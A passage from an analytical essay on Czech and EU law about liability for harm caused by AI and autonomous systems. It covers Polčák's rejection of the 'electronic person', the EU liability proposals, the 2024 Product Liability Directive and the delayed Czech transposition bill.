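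Polčák does not decide between Kelsen and Engliš. He notes that courts now routinely interpret statutes by their purpose, which seems to favour Engliš, but concedes that a common practice may still be mistaken. He claims that deciding whether purpose belongs in legal science directly implies a conclusion about the electronic person. This is probably too strong, because a follower of Kelsen could exclude purpose from legal science and still oppose electronic persons as bad policy, while a follower of Engliš would still have to find out whether electronic persons serve any useful purpose.

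### Polčák's case against the electronic person

Polčák places the burden of argument on those who support legal personhood for autonomous systems. Because they are proposing something new, he argues that lawmakers should reject it unless its supporters can show that it is useful or necessary. Nobody has to prove that it would be harmful. He then examines the two arguments he hears most often.

#### Uncertainty about who should pay

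Supporters of legal personhood say that people harmed by learning machines may have too many possible defendants or none. Polčák agrees that this is a problem, because the developer, the people who influenced the data and whoever decided to use the system may all have contributed to the harm. He therefore rejects a direct analogy with animals, since hardly anyone would consider suing the person who bred or trained a dog.

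Polčák borrows his solution from the law on animals, which designates the owner or keeper as the person responsible. Cars, aircraft and ships likewise have a registered owner or operator. For other autonomous systems, the law could attribute the machine's conduct to one specified person and, depending on the risk, require insurance, certification or testing.

Courts can sometimes attribute an automated system's mistakes to its operator without new legislation. epravo.cz's *Umělá inteligence před německými soudy* describes a German case about a database that used AI to evaluate public registers. The database confused two companies and reported that one faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the operator liable even though it had warned users that the process was fully automatic and could produce errors.

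Polčák concludes that the electronic person is neither suitable nor necessary. Giving a system a legal form does not make it able to prevent harm or pay for it, and a new form would noticeably raise transaction costs. People and companies can already bear the liability, but the law needs to define more exactly how they are responsible for what a system does. This seems right, and it also applies to Krausová's proposal, because her fund would work equally well without legal personhood for the system.

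Polčák's own alternative is less convincing in one respect. He thinks it makes little difference whether the developer, the operator or the owner pays, because the cost will end up in prices. That holds if insurers can tell safe models from dangerous ones and charge accordingly, but this is hard to do with learning machines. He also wants only one person to be responsible for each system, partly because insurance would then cost less. If that person were the mower's owner, the neighbour might lose her claim against the producer, and critics see much the same danger in the electronic person.

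#### Machines that suffer

The other argument is that the law has a moral duty to protect beings to the extent that they can be aware of their rights. Polčák considers machine suffering a highly debatable idea on the edge of science fiction, but accepts it for the sake of argument. He replies that all the moral systems relevant to European legal culture, Christian and secular, put human beings at the centre, and that even companies make sense only through their link to people. He concludes that claiming a *moral* reason for making anything else a subject of law would be contradictory.

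The premise goes too far, since utilitarians from Bentham onwards have counted the suffering of animals directly. Polčák's use of Kelsen is also in some tension with Kelsen's own views, because he applies Kelsen's word "ideological" to the wish to protect suffering machines, while Kelsen would have applied it to putting humans at the centre as well.

Polčák's practical answer does not depend on the premise. Even if machines could suffer, the law would not need to make them persons in order to forbid people to make them suffer. He refers to section 494 of the Civil Code, which gives live animals a special status but no legal personality. He accepts that machines may one day become complex enough to deserve closer moral attention, but would leave the question until that prospect is real.

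#### His conclusion

Polčák sees no moral or pragmatic reason to recognize autonomous systems as electronic persons. He would attribute the damage they cause, their earnings and anything new they create to existing natural and legal persons. He extends the moral objection to "partial personality" in copyright, citing Zibner's article. Zibner would answer that a status limited to authorship leaves humans in their dominant position.

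The burden is on supporters of legal personhood, so Polčák's conclusion depends on how completely he lists their arguments. His list omits Krausová's example of a robot that buys pills. He could probably attribute the purchase to the robot's user, as he does with earnings, but the chapter does not work this out.

Polčák calls the electronic person a muddled idea and is glad that it did not become Czech or EU policy. He would not dismiss it as harmless if it reached the legislative process, because he fears it could erode the central position of human beings in European legal culture. That fear makes sense for a legal status meant to protect machines for their own sake, but an electronic person created to compensate injured people would serve human interests, as a company does. The better objection to this second kind is his practical one, that it would not give the victim any more money.

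## Polčák and the EU's attempts to write liability rules for AI

The electronic person was one suggestion in a long resolution on robotics, and the EU pursued other parts of the resolution for years. *Umělá inteligence*, the unsigned 2024 textbook chapter, covers this history up to the AI Act.

### The Parliament's 2017 resolution

According to the chapter, the resolution grew out of the lasting interest of several members of the European Parliament and their assistants. They kept in close touch with academics, and the chapter says "without irony" that they understood the subject unusually well. The resolution opens with Frankenstein, Pygmalion and the Golem, and mentions Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". It mainly covers liability for damage and ethical principles derived from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The chapter credits it with correctly predicting the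 economic importance of autonomous systems, the early need for technical standards and the disputes over intellectual property.

The Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful behaviour. Under what the resolution calls risk management, the person best able to reduce the risk would be liable. The Parliament also thought that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. This makes sense for a factory robot with one instructor, but it makes less sense for Tay, which learned partly from anonymous Twitter users.

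The resolution describes a robot as something that is autonomous through sensors or exchange of data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least a minor physical form and is not biologically alive. The ability to learn is optional. The chapter describes the AI Act's definition, reached after years of stormy negotiation, as remarkably close to this one, except perhaps for the physical form. That exception matters for liability because a definition that requires a physical form excludes software used to refuse loans.

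### Economic incentives and legislation

In October 2017, the European Council, where the heads of government meet, devoted a few paragraphs to AI and blockchain together. The Commission, then under Jean-Claude Juncker, replied to both institutions in April 2018 with a communication called *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which covered investment, social and economic change, and the ethical and legal framework.

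The chapter attributes the emphasis on investment to Juncker's general policy of relying more on economic incentives than on legislation. The most important AI models came mainly from the United States and China, and the Commission hoped that private research funding would help Europe compete. It also expected that if the dominant systems were European, their makers would naturally build them on European values, and people could more easily enforce their rights against the companies that deployed them.

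The communication also covered access to data, which the chapter describes as Europe's main advantage over its competitors, especially in cultural heritage. The chapter calls the Commission somewhat visionary for raising privately held industrial data, but criticises it for practically ignoring copyright, which was already a known obstacle to machine learning. Copyright works still had no uniform title and, unlike physical goods, no single European market.

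A staff working document on liability accompanied the communication but attracted less attention. The chapter calls it fairly thorough for its time. The document discusses how victims could claim compensation when a machine causes harm and no person is directly at fault.

Ursula von der Leyen's Commission relied less on economic incentives and more on legislation, and work on new rules sped up. The chapter leaves open how far a statute can solve systemic problems that come with technological development. It seems to favor the earlier approach, though Polčák is not neutral, since he advised the Commission on robotics until a month before the communication came out.

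The argument for incentives also depends on European systems becoming dominant, but by the chapter's own account, the leading models in 2024 still came mainly from America and China. Legislation can work without European dominance, because a statute that makes importers liable would let a victim in Brno sue a company within the EU no matter where the machine was designed.

### Regulating a technology or its uses

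The chapter divides AI law into three connected areas. Ex ante rules set duties that a company must meet before anyone uses a system, ex post rules determine who pays after harm occurs, and rights to data determine what a system may learn from. The AI Act falls under ex ante rules. Krbušek (2024), in *Návrh směrnice o odpovědnosti za umělou inteligenci a revidovaná směrnice o odpovědnosti*, points out that the Act cannot guarantee full protection against damage, so victims still need ex post rules.

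Lawyers have disagreed about whether AI needs its own rules. Supporters point to its unusual character, its growing importance and the wide range of rights it can endanger. Opponents reply that machine learning, unlike nuclear technology, is not dangerous in itself, so the law should regulate risky uses instead. According to the chapter, the debate had no clear winner, and the resulting legislation in a sense proved both sides right.

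The chapter illustrates this with an international group of five experts who reviewed the first draft of the AI Act for a Czech research project. The organisers expected the draft's focus on a technology to be a main point of dispute, but only one expert objected to it. The others accepted it because the draft put few burdens on harmless systems. Almost anyone could meet the duties at the lowest level of risk, strict duties began with high-risk systems, and only unacceptable uses such as social scoring were banned. The final Act adds categories, including general-purpose models with and without systemic risk, but keeps this basic structure.

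The objection is stronger for liability rules than for the AI Act. If a liability rule applies only to AI, the victim must first show that what harmed her meets the legal definition of AI. She would not have to show this under a rule that covers all software.

### Proposals for strict liability, 2019 and 2020

In November 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. Like Polčák two years later, the group saw no need to give machines legal personality. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology, such as driverless vehicles, that can typically cause significant harm in public spaces. If one person used the machine while another continuously controlled it from the background, the group said the one with more control over the risk should be liable. This resembles the control test that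 Polčák found in the case law on online platforms.

The group also wanted machines to keep logs. If a log was missing, or the company refused reasonable access to it, the court would presume the facts that the victim could have used it to prove. Logs would only partly solve the problem of explainability, because a log may show that a mower detected a hand and kept going, but not why it did so.

The Parliament proposed a complete regulation on 20 October 2020. Fialová (2022), in *Kritické poznámky k návrhu nařízení o odpovědnosti za umělou inteligenci*, summarises its two regimes. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, with force majeure as their only defence, and would have to carry insurance. The proposal capped compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for other damage. Everyone harmed by the same operation of a system would share the cap, so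 if a driverless bus injured forty passengers equally, each could get at most 50,000 euros.

Operators of all other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not. An operator could do so by showing, for instance, that the system had started without his knowledge even though he had taken all reasonable precautions. He could also show that he had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates. The family with the mower would probably have won on this defence.

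The proposal was a directly applicable regulation, as Polčák had wanted in 2018, but it left out the protection for manufacturers and the guarantee fund he had proposed. It was closer to his 2021 idea of one responsible person for each machine.

### What a victim would have to prove

In *Směrnice o odpovědnosti za umělou inteligenci*, the European Commission (2022) proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of adopting the Parliament's model. It cited a 2020 survey in which European companies ranked liability among the three main obstacles to using AI. *Změna v odpovědnosti za inteligentní systémy*, on epravo.cz, explains that the directive would have helped victims prove claims they already had under national law, without creating any new ground of liability. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review.

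The second measure is the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which the European Parliament and the Council (2024) adopted to replace the 1985 directive. It keeps strict liability for defective products but extends the definition of "product" to software, including AI systems. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

| | AI Liability Directive (2022 proposal) | Product Liability Directive (2024) |
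| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can claim? | People and companies | People only |
| Against whom? | Anyone whose fault led to the harmful output | Producer; in some cases importer, representative, fulfilment service or seller |
| For what damage? | Any that national law compensates under its fault-based rules | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, private property and private data |
| Must she prove fault? | Yes, unless the defendant withholds evidence about a high-risk system | No |
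| Must she prove a defect? | No | Yes, unless a presumption applies |
| What must she prove about causation? | That the output caused the damage; the court may presume that the fault caused the output | That the defect caused the damage, unless a presumption applies |

#### Under the AI Liability Directive

The proposal's presumption of causation would have covered only the link between a breach of duty and the mower's behaviour. The neighbour would still have had to prove that someone breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, and that the mower's behaviour injured her. The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced that behaviour if this was reasonably likely. According to epravo.cz's *Směrnice o odpovědnosti za umělou inteligenci*, the defendant could always rebut this presumption, especially by proving that his fault could not have caused the damage.

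This would hardly have helped her against the family, because she could not prove that they had breached any duty. Moreover, the presumption applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when they were required and able to do so.

Her claim against the producer depended largely on whether the mower counted as a high-risk system under the AI Act. If it did, she could ask the court to order disclosure of evidence once she had shown that her claim was plausible. If the producer refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. If the mower was not high-risk, she had no right to disclosure under the directive, and the presumption of causation applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for her to prove it.

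#### Under the Product Liability Directive

Her position is much better under the second directive if the mower came on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, but *Oprava směrnice Evropského parlamentu a Rady (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), an official correction, changed the date.

She still has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, if the mower breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the producer failed to disclose relevant evidence. Cutting a hand on a garden boundary looks like an obvious malfunction. If the producer disputes this, and the case is so technically complex that she would have excessive difficulty proving the defect even after disclosure,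 she only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume it.

The directive also weakens the producer's argument that the mower learned to ignore people after the sale. When courts assess a product's safety, they must consider its ability to keep learning. The producer cannot rely on the fact that a defect arose later if it comes from software, or from missing safety updates, within the producer's control. A producer that can send updates has that control. The defence based on the state of scientific knowledge remains, unless a member state excludes it, but it now covers the whole period in which the producer keeps control.

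This goes in the opposite direction from the liability shield Polčák proposed for manufacturers in 2018. It fits better with his later account of platforms, in which liability increases with control.

### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

epravo.cz expected a final version of the AI Liability Directive fairly soon. Instead, the Commission announced in its work programme of February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it did so later that year.

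The household victim loses little from the withdrawal, since the product rules serve her better. People who suffered no injury or property damage lose the most. Suppose a bank's program wrongly rejects a loan application and the applicant misses a profitable purchase. The Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have asked for evidence about the program, because the AI Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Now she has to rely on Czech law and whatever information rights she has under other rules.

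### The Czech bill

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and the Czech Republic will almost certainly be late. In spring 2026, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) listed Hungary as having finished this, while the Czech draft was still in the government's legislative database. *Do občanského zákoníku míří novinka* (Mikešová, 2026) reported that the government approved an amendment in August that extends the definition of a product to digital technology, including AI.

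The Chamber of Deputies' *Návrh pořadu 38. schůze* (2026), a draft agenda for a session starting on 3 December, still listed a government bill amending the Civil Code for its first reading. The agenda does not describe the bill's content, but it is very probably this one. The government was not seeking approval for it at the first reading, as it was for several other bills, so it would still need two more readings in the Chamber, then the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

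The delay could affect people injured by products sold in the meantime. The lawyer Jiří Šarmír wrote on epravo.cz in March 2026 that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a directive generally cannot impose duties on private parties by itself. Czech courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they could hardly read its detailed presumptions into a Code that does not contain them. A victim who lost for this reason might be able to claim compensation from the Czech state.

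Šarmír also found a gap in the draft that the ministry submitted in December 2025. Under the draft, the court presumes a defect if the defendant unlawfully fails to produce evidence, but the draft does not seem to create a duty to produce it. If the neighbour asked for the mower's sensor data and the company refused, the refusal might not be unlawful, and the presumption would not apply. Czech courts can already order someone to hand over a document or an object, but Šarmír thinks that using this power to help one party meet its burden of proof would violate the equality of the parties. This is perhaps too pessimistic, because courts have to interpret the rules of procedure in line with the directive, which would give them a good reason to use the power. An express duty would still be safer for victims.

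He also objects that companies will no longer be able to claim under the product rules in their own right. They will usually have to sue for breach of contract or prove fault. This is a fairly small change, since the present rules already exclude damage to things used mainly for business.

### Polčák's problems under the new rules

The textbook still describes the AI Liability Directive as a pending proposal, and no later comment by Polčák on its withdrawal or on the new product rules has been found. Any assessment of how far the current rules deal with the problems he raised is therefore an inference.

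The rules deal best with a machine that has changed since its sale, because the producer often remains liable for what the machine has learned. The producer also cannot reduce its liability to the victim because a third person contributed to the damage, for example by giving the machine bad data.

In 2021 Polčák wanted one person to be responsible for each autonomous system, but the EU rules do not require this. National law still governs the liability of owners and deployers, so if the producer proves that the mower was not defective, the careful family would probably still pay nothing and the neighbour would get no compensation.

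The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims who get nothing because no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent. This is close to what Polčák proposed in 2018, but the schemes are optional, and there is no general guarantee fund for harm for which nobody is liable.

Most of the harm Tay caused would still fall outside the new rules. Tay would now count as a product because it is software, but hateful messages do not physically injure anyone or damage property. A person insulted in them could claim under the new directive only if she had suffered medically recognised harm to her mental health. Otherwise she would have to prove under national law that Microsoft was at fault, without the presumption of causation that the withdrawn AI liability directive would have given her.
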